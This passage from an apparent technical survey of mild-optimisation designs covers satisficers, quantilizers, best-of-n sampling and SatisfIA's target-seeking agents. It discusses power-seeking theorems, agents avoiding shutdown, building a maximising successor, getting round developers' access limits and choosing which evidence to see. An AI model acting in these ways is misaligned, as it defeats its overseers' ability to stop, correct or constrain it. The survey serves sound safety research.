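A small example shows what the theorem means for a satisficer. An agent can bring about one of three outcomes: shutdown, X or Y. Their utilities are 1, 0.6 and 0.2 in some order, and the threshold is 0.5, so the outcomes at 1 and 0.6 are always acceptable and the one at 0.2 never is. The agent picks at random between the two acceptable outcomes. There are six possible orders:

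| Shutdown | X | Y | Satisficer avoids shutdown | Maximiser avoids shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The satisficer always avoids shutdown in two of the six orders and does so with probability 1/2 in the other four, so its average probability of avoiding shutdown is (4 × 1/2 + 2 × 1)/6 = 2/3. No order makes shutdown more likely than survival. The theorem requires at least twice as many orders to favour survival as favour shutdown, and this holds because 2 ≥ 2 × 0. Turner and Tadepalli give a similar example with utilities of 10, 5 and 0 and a threshold of 3. They write in the caption that two-thirds of the orders strictly favour survival, but their figures show two orders in favour and four ties.

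The maximiser's average chance of avoiding shutdown is also 2/3, because it is certain to accept shutdown in two orders and to avoid it in four. Changing the threshold doesn't alter the average either. At 0.7 only the best outcome passes, so the satisficer acts like the maximiser. At 0.1 every outcome passes, and the satisficer avoids shutdown with a probability of 2/3 in every order. Each outcome has the same chance when averaged over all the orders, because the rule treats all three outcomes alike. With 999 other outcomes instead of two, the average chance of avoiding shutdown would be 99.9 per cent for both the satisficer and the maximiser.

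A designer who knows the agent's goal will find the individual rows more useful than the average. If shutdown has a utility of 1, the maximiser always shuts down and the satisficer does so only half the time, so the satisficer is worse. If shutdown has a utility of 0.6, the satisficer is better, because it sometimes shuts down and the maximiser never does.

Changing the tie-break rule affects the result much more than changing the threshold does. A satisficer that always chooses shutdown when shutdown is acceptable shuts down in four of the six orders, so its average chance of avoiding shutdown falls from 2/3 to 1/3. The theorem doesn't cover this agent, because the agent's choice depends on which outcome is shutdown as well as on the utilities. The theorem also doesn't generally cover an agent that takes the first acceptable plan or the one that uses the fewest resources. Whether those agents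 avoid shutdown depends on where shutdown comes in the search, or on how its resource use compares with that of the alternatives.

### How far the theorem reaches

Designers don't choose goals by shuffling utilities at random. One commenter on Turner's work imagined a game of up to a million steps, in which the agent can quit at any step but is rewarded for quitting at only one. If every step is equally likely to be the rewarded one, then under most goals the agent does better by continuing at step 436. But a developer who wants the agent to quit at step 436 can reward it for doing so. The theorem becomes worrying when developers don't know what goal they have produced or don't foresee what it will lead to. Turner thought much of the alignment problem comes from not knowing the consequences of an objective.

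Turner and Tadepalli say they have not proved that anyone will build AI agents that seek power over the world. Their theorem doesn't apply to a system that nobody can retarget. A system may also be retargetable over its next action but not over final outcomes, which Turner and Tadepalli consider less worrying. They also didn't see how to apply the theorem to some more realistic models, in which the agent sees only part of a world with infinitely many states.

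Turner and Tadepalli used another game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, to discuss learning systems. A player who leaves the first room can see far more screens than one who stays, so agents that can reach those screens will leave under most goals. But DQN, an early deep-learning system, explored so poorly that no reward for collecting items could get it out of the first room. It wasn't retargetable in this sense, so the argument didn't apply to it. They speculated that better training methods will produce more retargetable systems, since much of a system's usefulness comes from being able to redirect it to many tasks.

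Other researchers have questioned how much follows from results like these. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. But he thinks it may not help much with prediction, because ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires knowing something about its goals. He considers the claim more predictive for agents with a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, is sceptical that such theorems support the idea that AI may soon threaten humanity's existence.

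Turner came to think he had made a serious mistake in his earlier work by treating the reward used in training as the trained system's goal. Reward changes a network during training, but the resulting network may not be trying to get reward. He also came to agree with a critic he had once argued against that thinking about optimal policies was misguided. He still thought the theorems were informative about agents that plan using an internal utility function, and he considered the 2022 paper more relevant to realistic systems than the earlier work. The result therefore holds for a trained satisficer if it chooses by the expected utility of outcomes, but we can infer little from it about a system that has only learned habits.

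### A lazy agent and a hard-working servant

Yudkowsky and Soares made the case against satisficers again in 2025, on an *If Anyone Builds It* page that asks readers to imagine somebody who hates doing any more work than necessary. If this person saw an easy way to create a much harder-working mind, they could pass all their work on to it for good, so they are less safe to be around than they seem. A lazy AI could do the same, and it wouldn't object to curing its own laziness if that took little enough effort.

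They also consider an AI that doesn't mind work and does whatever gets the job done. It might find building the harder-working mind about as easy as doing the job itself. The AI that hates work breaks ties between acceptable plans by choosing the one that takes it the least effort, while the other AI takes whichever acceptable plan it comes across. In the table of painting plans, either tie-break could lead to writing the maximising program, which passes the threshold and takes one hour, while the quickest modest plan that passes takes two.

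The argument holds only if building the successor takes less effort than doing the task. If writing the program took 100 hours and painting a car took two, an agent that wanted to save effort would gain from the program only if it expected to paint more than 50 cars. It would paint a single car itself. A small task with a definite end therefore gives a lazy agent less reason to build a helper than an open-ended job does. This protection weakens if a suitable helper already exists and the agent can start it with a single command. It also does little to restrain the AI that doesn't mind work.

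The successor also has to be reliable. If the agent thinks the new mind has only a 0.90 chance of producing a pink car, the plan fails the threshold of 0.95. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody knows how to give an AI a particular goal robustly, and an AI might face the same difficulty when it builds another. The difficulty is smaller if the agent instead edits its own decision rule, because it can keep its existing goal.

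Restricting access also limits what an agent can do. It can't edit its own weights if it can't reach them, or start other programs if its developers have blocked it from doing so. These limits hold whatever the agent's attitude to work, but only if it is unable, or at least not inclined, to get round them. A satisficer would accept a plan that gets round them as long as the plan met its threshold.

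It is hardest to judge what training would produce. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that it might produce some real laziness, but they doubt the laziness would last once the AI could reflect on and change itself. On *If Anyone Builds It*'s longer page about laziness, they say their analogies only approximate the underlying reason. They argue that planning that pushes on the world in some direction is simpler and more stable than planning that pushes a little, but not too much, and avoids building anything that would push harder.

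That is plausible for an agent that works out its actions from a goal, but less clear for a system whose restraint is a habit. Gradient descent doesn't favour whichever behaviour has the shorter description in plain English, and a network that has finished thousands of tasks and stopped may have learned to stop without learning a general rule about how hard to pursue a goal. The habit could then carry over to new situations or fail in the first unfamiliar one. Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction concerns superintelligence, so good behaviour by a weaker system would be only modest evidence against it.

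Arbital suggests that, in a more robust design, an agent's limit on how hard it may optimise would also have to count the optimisation done by anything it builds. Building a second agent with the same limit might then be acceptable, but building a maximiser would not. To enforce this, the designer needs a measure of optimisation that covers the agent's tools and helpers as well as the agent itself. Even a thermostat pushes a room towards a set temperature. Counting every such device would rule out most useful work, but ignoring them all would leave the agent a way round the limit.

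## Quantilizers, which pick at random from the better options

A satisficer that picks at random among its acceptable plans can easily pick a terrible one, because its list may contain any number of extreme plans. A quantilizer also picks at random, but it gives more weight to more ordinary plans. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the design in a paper for a 2016 workshop. According to *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of her work, she wanted an agent that doesn't take strange shortcuts when its objective leaves out something its operators care about.

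### Drawing from the top of a trusted distribution

The designer starts with a base distribution, which is a set of actions with a probability for each. It should describe behaviour that the designer already trusts, such as what people would do in the same position. The designer also needs a score to rank the actions. This will usually be a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for what the designer wants. Finally, the designer picks a fraction q between 0 and 1. At each decision, the agent then follows these steps:

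1. Rank the actions in the base distribution by expected score.
2. Starting from the top, keep actions until their base probabilities add up to q.
3. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

The last action to make the cut may have more probability than there is room for, in which case only the part that fits counts. Suppose the job is again to produce a pink car, the base distribution describes what car painters do, and q is 0.1:

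| Plan | Chance of a pink car | Base probability | Quantilizer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a maximising program and leave it running | 0.99999999 | 0.000001 | 0.00001 |
| Take over a paint factory | 0.9999 | 0.000001 | 0.00001 |
| Two coats, then an inspection | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| One coat, then an inspection | 0.97 | 0.3 | 0.59998 |
| One coat, no inspection | 0.90 | 0.659998 | 0 |

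A maximiser would choose the program at the top of the table. The quantilizer chooses it once in 100,000 decisions and nearly always paints the car and inspects it. Its overall chance of success is about 0.978, compared with 0.925 for the painters. Listing 97 factories as separate plans made a takeover more likely for the satisficer that picked at random, but it doesn't for the quantilizer, because the 97 plans share a single base probability of one in a million.

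With q = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, the agent behaves more like a maximiser limited to actions in the base distribution.

### A limit on harm that nobody has foreseen

Let D(a) be the base probability of an action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. An action that makes the cut has Q(a) = D(a)/q, except that the last one may get less, and every other action has Q(a) = 0. So for every action,

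Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be any harm that the action does and the score leaves out, measured so that it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all the actions gives

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the base distribution's. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore does at most ten times as much harm on average as the base distribution, and one with q = 0.01 does at most 100 times as much. The proof works for any c, so the designer doesn't have to anticipate specific harms such as floods, deaths or stolen paint.

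MIRI adds that no other method with this guarantee does better on the score. Suppose a method made some action more than 1/q times likelier than the base distribution does. If that action were the only harmful one, expected harm would exceed the limit. A method that guarantees the limit for every possible harm must therefore keep each action's probability at or below D(a)/q. The quantilizer gets the highest expected score under this constraint by giving the best action its maximum probability, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. A designer who knows more about the harm can do better; for example, a ban on theft would be enough if theft were the only danger.

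An alternative is to give the agent a bonus for acting like a person and let it maximise the total of reward and bonus. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) points out that such an agent can settle on a single action. If the base distribution contains a million equally likely actions, the chosen one becomes a million times more likely, and it may be harmful.

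Carey also splits an agent's true performance into its score and a hidden part that the designer left out, and shows that the best method depends on the limits of the hidden part. The quantilizer has the best guarantee when there is a limit on how good the hidden part can be but no limit on how bad. If the hidden losses are limited and the hidden benefits are not, either maximising the score or imitating people gives a better guarantee. If neither has a limit, only exact imitation has any guarantee, because any other method takes some actions less often than people do, and the benefits of those actions might have made up for the harms.

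### Choosing q

Suppose one in a million of the actions in the base distribution leads to disaster, and q is 0.01. The chance of disaster for each decision is then at most 0.000001/0.01, or one in ten thousand. Over 1,000 separate decisions with the same base risk, the total risk is at most 10 per cent, compared with about 0.1 per cent for people making the same decisions.

The quantilizer reaches this limit only if every disastrous action ranks in the top 1 per cent. If the disasters come from incompetence, they will probably rank low and the quantilizer will avoid them. But if the argument about resources is right, some dangerous actions would rank very high, so a cautious designer has to plan for the full 10 per cent. Raising q to 0.1 would lower the limit to 1 per cent over 1,000 decisions.

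If the designer can also estimate the average hidden harm, a short calculation gives the best q. Let the scores in the base distribution be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let the expected hidden harm be 0.02 in the same units. The top fraction q has an average score of 1 − q/2, and its hidden harm is at most 0.02/q, so the agent's true performance is at least

1 − q/2 − 0.02/q.

The guarantee is largest at q = 0.2, where it equals 0.80. Pure imitation guarantees 0.48. At q = 0.01, the guarantee falls to about −1, so a designer who is too selective can do worse than one who doesn't select at all. The calculation is the same for a searcher who loses 0.02 per draw, because that searcher needs 1/q draws on average to find an option in the top fraction q. But the searcher is certain to lose 0.02 on each draw, while the quantilizer's hidden harm may be much smaller than its limit.

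Quantilizers sacrifice the most performance for this safety when good results are rare in the base distribution. If one plan in a billion would cure a disease, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks such a plan at most once in ten million tries. To make the cure likely, q would have to be about one in a billion, and then a disaster with a base probability of one in a million could become certain. Arbital raises a similar long-run problem, which is that a quantilizer's policies would probably fall short of good outcomes if those outcomes are very improbable on the world's present course. Quantilizers are therefore best suited to tasks that people already sometimes do well.

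### Finding a distribution to trust

The example assumed that one in a million actions in the base distribution is disastrous, but a designer would have to establish that rate. If the designer examines 10,000 human actions and finds no disasters, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (at the usual 95 per cent confidence level). With q = 0.01, the chance of disaster at each decision could then be as high as about 3 per cent.

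One suggestion is to train a model to predict what people would do and use its predictions as the base distribution. But a very accurate model may leave the quantilizer little to choose from. If the model gives one action a probability of 99.9 per cent, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes that action at least 90 per cent of the time, because the other actions have a combined probability of 0.1 per cent, which the quantilizer can multiply by at most 100. A designer could get more variety by combining predictions for many people or by changing details such as the order in which the options appear.

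The remaining 0.1 per cent may also consist of things that no person would do. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study this problem in agents that are penalised for straying from a base distribution, an approach they call closely related to quantilization. They consider an ideal predictor that weighs every explanation a computer program could express and gives shorter programs more weight. One explanation of a person's behaviour is that they will carry on as before. Another is that they will do so only until something unprecedented happens, and then pursue reward whatever the consequences. Both fit the past equally well. The second takes a little more code, so it gets less weight, but further data can't count against it until that event occurs.

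If the extra code came to 20 bits, the second explanation would have at least a millionth of the weight of the first (2<sup>20</sup> is about a million). Cohen and colleagues study agents with a limit on KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. A limit of 20 bits would let such an agent turn a one-in-a-million behaviour into a certainty. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 never departs from its base distribution by more than about 6.6 bits, and it could raise the probability of that behaviour to at most one in ten thousand. So the problem is less severe for a quantilizer, unless q is tiny.

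Cohen and colleagues also trained an agent on top of Mixtral, a language model, and found that the agent exploited the fact that the model rarely rules out simple behaviours. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. They propose an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure what a person would do. In theory this avoids the problem, but they couldn't test the ideal version because it takes too much computation to run.

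### Ordinary steps that add up to an extraordinary plan

The limit of 1/q applies to each draw from the base distribution, and a long task may involve many draws. If each decision does separate harm, the harms add up, as they did over the 1,000 decisions. But if the harm comes from a combination of decisions, the factors of 1/q multiply, so an agent that quantilizes each of T steps can make a particular sequence up to (1/q)<sup>T</sup> times more likely. For six steps with q = 0.1, that is up to a million times more likely.

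Suppose an agent writes a program line by line. At each of 20 points, a trusted programmer would be equally likely to write either of two harmless-looking lines, so they would write any particular version of the program about one time in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 can pick its preferred line at every point and produce the same version every time. That version might be malicious even though every line is ordinary. MIRI reports that Taylor recognised this weakness and showed that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

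The agent can avoid the problem by ranking whole programs and drawing one from the top half, so that no program becomes more than twice as likely. But it must then predict how complete plans will turn out, and it has much less room to improve on people. In a task of 1,000 steps, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can make a whole plan up to 100 times likelier, an average increase of about 0.5 per cent per step. The designer must also decide where one plan ends and the next begins. An agent that quantilizes each day's work as a whole can still build up something harmful over a month.

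### Harms that people already do

Suppose 2 per cent of the trades in a base distribution rely on inside information, and these are the most profitable trades. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 will then trade on inside information every time. The upper limit on its probability of doing so is 0.02/0.01 = 2, which has no effect because a probability cannot exceed 1. In general, the limit is useful only for actions whose base probability is well below q.

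The designer can raise q or clean up the base distribution. With q = 0.5, at most 4 per cent of trades would use inside information. If q stays at 0.01 but a filter first removes 99 per cent of such trades, the limit is about 2 per cent. Some people have asked why a quantilizer shouldn't discard the very top of the ranking, where the strangest plans may be. That helps if the designer has evidence that the harm is concentrated there. Without such evidence, it lowers the agent's score without improving the guarantee.

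Harm is harder to filter out when it comes from ordinary actions with large and unpredictable effects. A decision about when to leave for work might lead, through a long chain of events, to something wonderful or terrible. Across many people, these effects may roughly cancel out. A quantilizer that can foresee some of them might keep the harms and lose the benefits, and MIRI lists this among the design's known problems. Carey's formula gives an idea of the size. If k is the average hidden loss in the base distribution and no action has a hidden benefit greater than b, the possible hidden loss is

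k/q + b × (1/q − 1).

With q = 0.01 and b = 1, the second term is 99, which could easily outweigh anything the agent gains on its score.

### When the base distribution includes building a maximiser

Writing a maximising program ranks first in the table of painting plans, and the quantilizer rarely picks it only because car painters rarely do it. Taylor uses this to answer the standard objection to satisficers. She argues that building a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice but isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. Arbital describes this as the key idea in her design.

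*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper about agents that are part of the world they act on, is less encouraging. It argues that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep its way of choosing when it improves itself or builds other agents. The base distribution makes a switch to another method unlikely at any one decision, but the agent's score doesn't penalize the switch, so the design isn't fully reflectively stable. If the chance of a switch is one in 100,000 per decision, as in the table, the risk over 1,000 decisions is about 1 per cent.

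The base distribution matters even more if it describes software engineers instead of painters, because engineers routinely write optimising programs. If 1 per cent of them would handle a task by building a powerful agent, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 might do so 10 per cent of the time. The designer can remove such actions from the base distribution, but must first decide which programs count as maximisers, and ordinary engineering work includes many borderline cases.

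### Quantilizing human players

Carey tested quantilization on three simulated tasks, using recordings of people's play as the base distribution. Each agent learned from a proxy, and Carey then measured its performance on what the designer really wanted:

| Task | Recordings | Proxy | True performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, a car between two hills | 901 | Distance to the right | Finishing quickly |
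| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Time kept going plus distance covered |
| Video Pinball, an Atari game | 380 | Score in the game | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball |

For each task, Carey ranked the recordings by the proxy, kept the top fraction q and trained a neural network to imitate the players' moves in them. He tried values of q from 0.5 to 0.01. For comparison, he trained a network to imitate all the recordings and an agent to maximise the proxy by trial and error.

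The maximisers scored well on the proxy and badly on true performance in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finishing line, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely. The quantilizers did better than the maximisers on every task.

The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, the one with q = 0.01 performed much better than the imitator, but those with larger q were barely better. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Only the Hopper result with a small q fully supports the claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks.

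Carey had expected the best results in Video Pinball, because it was the only task that met the guarantee's requirement that the hidden part of the performance never be positive. He notes that the networks learned from only a sample of human play and could only approximate the quantilizer's distribution. The samples were also small. The top 1 per cent is about four of the 380 pinball games and about 38 of the Hopper recordings. Hopper had another advantage, since people who leaned further forward also tended to perform better, so selecting on the proxy selected better play, at least within the range of what people did.

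### Taking the best of n samples

LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more a theoretical tool than a practical design, but developers already use something close to it with language models. They sample n answers from the model, score each with a reward model (a network trained to predict which answers people prefer) and keep the one with the highest score. The language model's usual answers serve as the base distribution.

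This method, called best-of-n, has the same limit on unknown harm as a quantilizer with q = 1/n. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the n samples, and the chance that it is among them is at most n times its chance of appearing in one sample. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses this limit to show how a reward model's mistakes can multiply. If the reward model has an error rate of 1 per cent when it compares ordinary answers, the rate can reach 16 per cent for the best of 16.

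The two methods differ in how they spread their choices below that limit. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) gives the factor by which best-of-n changes an answer's probability as

n × F<sup>n−1</sup>,

where F is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than this one. With n = 100, an answer at the very top becomes 100 times likelier, but one at the edge of the top 1 per cent becomes only about 37 times likelier. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes every answer in the top 1 per cent 100 times likelier and never picks anything else. For KL divergence, researchers often used the formula log(n) − (n − 1)/n as the exact value for best-of-n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, proved that it is only an upper limit. The table shows how the methods compare when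 no two answers have the same score:

| | Best of 100 | Quantilizer with q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest increase in any answer's probability | 100 times | 100 times |
| Chance of an answer from outside the top 1 per cent | 37 per cent | 0 |
| Average share of ordinary answers it beats | 99.0 per cent | 99.5 per cent |
| Upper limit on KL divergence (natural logarithms) | 3.6 | 4.6 |

Best-of-n therefore scores slightly lower for the same protection against unknown harm, and stays closer to the base distribution in KL divergence. It is also easier to run, because the developer doesn't have to work out which score marks the top 1 per cent. A developer who wants something closer to a quantilizer can sample 1,000 answers and pick one of the top ten at random. No answer is then more than 100 times as likely as under the base distribution, because it is up to 1,000 times as likely to appear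 in the sample and then has at most a one-in-ten chance of being picked. The share of picks from outside the true top 1 per cent falls to about 12 per cent.

Neither method makes the reward model more accurate, and taking the best of too many samples can make answers worse. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment in which this happened with more than 16 samples when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tries to correct the score by subtracting a penalty when an answer is unusual for the model, on the grounds that a reward model is reliable only on typical answers. It compares the reward model, the penalty and the two combined on mathematics and reasoning problems. With any score, choosing the best of n samples makes an answer at most n times as likely as it was in the base distribution,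 so the penalty can improve the choice without weakening that limit.

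## Aiming at a target instead of as high as possible

A satisficer accepts any plan above its threshold, and a quantilizer favours the best of the plans that people sometimes carry out. Neither rejects a plan for scoring too high. A thermostat, by contrast, corrects a room that is too hot as well as one that is too cold, and several researchers have tried to design agents that likewise treat overshooting a target as a failure.

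### A satisficer with an upper limit

In 2017, Armstrong considered a satisficer with two limits. It accepts a plan a only if

t<sub>1</sub> ≤ EU(a) ≤ t<sub>2</sub>.

If the agent that had to produce a pink car accepted only plans with a chance of success between 0.95 and 0.98, the only acceptable plan on its list would be one coat and an inspection, at 0.97. The upper limit rules out both taking over the paint factory and writing the maximising program. It also rules out two coats and an inspection, at 0.99, although nobody would object to that plan.

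However, the agent can bring an extreme plan back into the range by making it worse. Suppose it writes the maximising program with probability 0.97 and otherwise does nothing. The expected score is 0.97, so the plan passes. In Armstrong's own example, the range is 0.8 to 1, and an agent meets it with a policy that succeeds completely 90 per cent of the time and otherwise scores nothing. He described such a plan as an extreme policy mixed with inefficiency, and concluded that this kind of agent wasn't really any better than an ordinary satisficer.

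The limits also apply to the agent's own estimate, which can give it a reason to control what evidence it sees. Suppose an agent has to keep its estimate of some probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and a video would settle the question. If the estimate is 0.5, the agent should not watch the video. If the estimate is 0.3, no evidence can be expected to raise it, but the agent can look for evidence with a good chance of moving it into the range. Armstrong suggested getting an unreliable person to watch the video and describe it vaguely. That might give a 20 per cent chance of an estimate of 0.5 and an 80 per cent chance of 0.25, which still average 0.3.

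A commenter proposed that the agent could rewrite itself to trust a news source that supported its plan. Armstrong answered that this wouldn't work because the agent would have to judge the rewrite with its present, unbiased beliefs. He still thought the design was very unstable and expected the agent to quickly rewrite itself into another kind of agent.

### Meeting a target step by step

Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and his collaborators also set a target for the average result, but they specify how the agent reaches it. Their project, SatisfIA, avoids utility functions. Each task has a measure, such as the number of apples in a house, and a target for it, which they call an aspiration, and the design does not treat a higher number as better.

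Suppose one action adds 2 to the measure, another adds 10, and the target is 4. The agent takes the second action with probability

p = (4 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.25

and the first with probability 0.75. The average is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4.

For a task with several steps, the agent needs to know what it can still achieve. In the method that *Formal framework, basic algorithm* sets out, it works backwards from the end of the task and calculates the lowest and highest average totals it could reach from each state, and after each action. At each step it then does the following:

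1. For each action, set a target as close to the current one as the action's reachable range allows.
2. Pick one action whose target is at or below the current one, and another whose target is at or above it.
3. Choose between them at random, with the probability that makes their average equal the current target.
4. Carry out the chosen action and observe the new state.
5. Find where the action's target lay within the action's range, and set the new target at the same relative position in the new state's range.

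In the project's example, a household robot goes shopping for apples. It can stay at home, walk to the market, or take public transport, which has a one-in-three chance of arriving after the market has closed. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three apples. Suppose the target is 2.5:

| Action | Lowest average | Highest average | Target for this action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
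| Walk | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Public transport | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |

If the robot considers staying and walking, it walks with a probability of 5/6 and buys one pack. If it considers staying and public transport, it always takes public transport, because that action can meet the target by itself. The target of 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. If the robot reaches the market, its new target is 3.75, a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, so it buys two packs with a probability of 0.25 and one pack otherwise. If it arrives too late, its new target is 0. The average is 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5, which matches the original target.

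SatisfIA proved that this method meets its target on average if the agent predicts the effects of its actions correctly, the first target is within reach, the number of states is finite, and the agent can never return to an earlier state. The random choice in step 3 keeps the average on target. Step 5 does too, because the new targets sit at the same relative position in every state the action might lead to.

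A guarantee about averages suits a repeated task, such as a weekly shopping trip. If the household eats 21 apples a week and likes to keep five in reserve, it can set the target at 21 + (5 − x), where x is the current stock. Buying too many apples one week lowers the next week's target, so the errors tend to cancel out. An agent that does a job only once has no later chance to make up for a bad result.

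An agent that meets its target on average can also cause terrible outcomes. It could meet any reachable target on average by maximising with some probability and otherwise minimising. SatisfIA gives the example of an agent that has to restore the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level, and does so on average by randomising between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Armstrong's design has the same weakness.

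The step-by-step method reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. If the current target lies outside the range of the action the agent takes, the target moves to one end of that range, and from then on the agent acts as a maximiser or a minimiser. The robot that walks to the market, for example, buys as little as it can. This is harmless when the choice is between one pack and two. In a riskier setting, the designer can replace the maximising and minimising policies that define the ranges with milder ones. The designer can also give the agent a range to aim for, such as 19 to 23 apples, so that it doesn't need a policy that hits an exact average.

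### Several criteria and a triangle of policies

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extended the method to several measures at once. One of its examples is buying ten pieces of fruit, in any combination of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. The paper represents such a task as a set of acceptable average results. The set has to be convex, meaning that every point on a straight line between two acceptable results is also acceptable. This lets the agent mix acceptable policies and still get an acceptable average result.

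With one measure, the reachable results lie between a lowest and a highest value. With two measures, the method uses three reference policies, whose average results form the corners of a triangle. The agent can reach any point inside the triangle by mixing the three policies. In general, d measures require d + 1 reference policies.

At each step, the agent picks one action freely, by any criterion the designer likes, and one more in the direction of each corner. It then gives the free choice the highest probability that keeps the average result inside the target set. For example, if the free choice would cost too much, the agent balances it by giving some probability to a cheaper action. Dima and colleagues proved that this method meets the target whenever the target is reachable and the agent's model is correct.

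Preparation time for a task grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states, which makes the method practical for larger problems than one that compares whole policies. Dima and colleagues couldn't prove how long it takes to find suitable reference policies, but in simulations with small random environments, the number of attempts grew roughly in proportion to the number of measures.

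The measures can also be probabilities. A designer could require at least a 0.95 chance of a pink car and at most a 0.001 chance of an injury. An ordinary maximiser with one score might accept a higher chance of injury to make the pink car more certain, but this agent may not go above 0.001 for any reason. However, the limit covers only the events the designer listed, and only the probabilities the agent's model assigns to them.

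### Learning to hit a target

SatisfIA's first attempts used learning instead of planning. *Aspiration-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes them as a bachelor's internship project under Heitzig's supervision. The project started from Q-learning, in which a program learns from experience how much total reward to expect after each action in each state. These estimates are called Q-values, and an ordinary Q-learner takes the action with the highest Q-value.

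The simplest variant in *Aspiration-based Q-learning*, the project's report of its results, aims at a fixed fraction λ of the way from the lowest Q-value to the highest at every step. It minimises when λ is 0 and maximises when λ is 1. In bandit problems, a λ of 0.5 gives a result halfway between the worst and the best. This relationship changes in problems where an action also affects what the agent can do next. In one small example, the average result is 20λ², so a λ of 0.5 gives 5 instead of 10. A designer therefore can't tell in advance which λ will produce a particular result.

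Another variant starts with a target for the whole task and subtracts each reward as it arrives. Suppose the target is 10 and the first action is equally likely to bring a reward of 1 or 15. After a reward of 1, the agent collects the remaining 9 and finishes on target. After a reward of 15, it needs −5, which no action can provide, so it finishes with 15. Its average total is therefore 12.5, above the target of 10. Adjusting the target to what is still reachable, as the planning method does, fixes this in theory.

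In the experiments, though, subtracting rewards gave more stable results than adjusting the target. A maximiser only has to know which action is best, but an agent that adjusts its target needs accurate values. Suppose an agent believes the actions worth 2 and 10 are worth only 1 and 5. To hit a target of 4, it takes the second action with a probability of 0.75, so its true average is 8. If it believes that even the better action is worth less than 4, it always takes that action and behaves like a maximiser. Similarly, early in training in the experiments, when Q-values were too low, the agent favoured the maximising actions whatever its target.

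A later version learned the lower and upper bounds separately. In a boat-racing game and a repeated bandit problem, its estimates were still too low after 100,000 training steps. After a million steps, adjusting the target worked as well as subtracting rewards. The agent still did poorly on a third task, finding the exit of an empty grid.

SatisfIA then switched to planning with a world model given to the agent, because the difficulties came more from the learning algorithms than from the idea of a target. A given model makes the idea easier to study, but a real agent would have to learn its own. If the learned model underestimates what the agent's actions can achieve, the agent will overshoot as the Q-learners did.

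### Choosing among the policies that fit

Many policies can usually meet a target, whereas a maximiser usually has only one best policy or a few that tie, so aiming at a target lets designers look for a safe policy among several. SatisfIA doesn't rely on random choice to find a safe one, because a large share of the policies that meet the target might be unsafe. Its design also doesn't fit the assumptions of Turner's theorem about satisficers, because its agents don't choose by expected utility alone.

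The project's idea is to use general criteria that need no list of human values. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that keep the results from varying widely, or that resemble what people do in similar situations. They also define a "disordering potential", which measures how unpredictable the future would become if the agent tried to make it so. For a state s,

H(s) = log Σ<sub>a</sub> exp(H(s, a)),

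where H(s, a) is the average unpredictability still possible after action a, including any randomness in what the action does. At the end of the task, H is zero. In a predictable world where every choice leads to a different state, exp(H) is the number of different futures the agent can bring about. An agent that runs a paint factory can bring about far more futures than one with a brush and a tin of paint, so a penalty on H counts against the takeover without any mention of factories.

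The measure doesn't account for how good or bad those futures are. A machine that can put a pack of cards in any order has about 8 × 10<sup>67</sup> possible results and a disordering potential of about 156. A machine that can only choose whether to open a dam has two possible results and a potential of 0.7. If the agent's model keeps track of the order of the cards, the card machine counts as far more dangerous by this criterion.

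Simple criteria can also have unexpected effects over several steps. SatisfIA considered an agent that has a week to collect 14 apples and can harvest or eat up to six a day. Two criteria seemed likely to prevent extreme behaviour, but each caused it on different days:

| What the agent tries to do | Apples harvested each day |
|---|---|
| Keep its remaining target near the middle of what it can reach | 6, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
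| Keep each day's harvest small | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6 |
| Both, with equal weight | 6, 4, 2, 1, then the last apple on a random later day |

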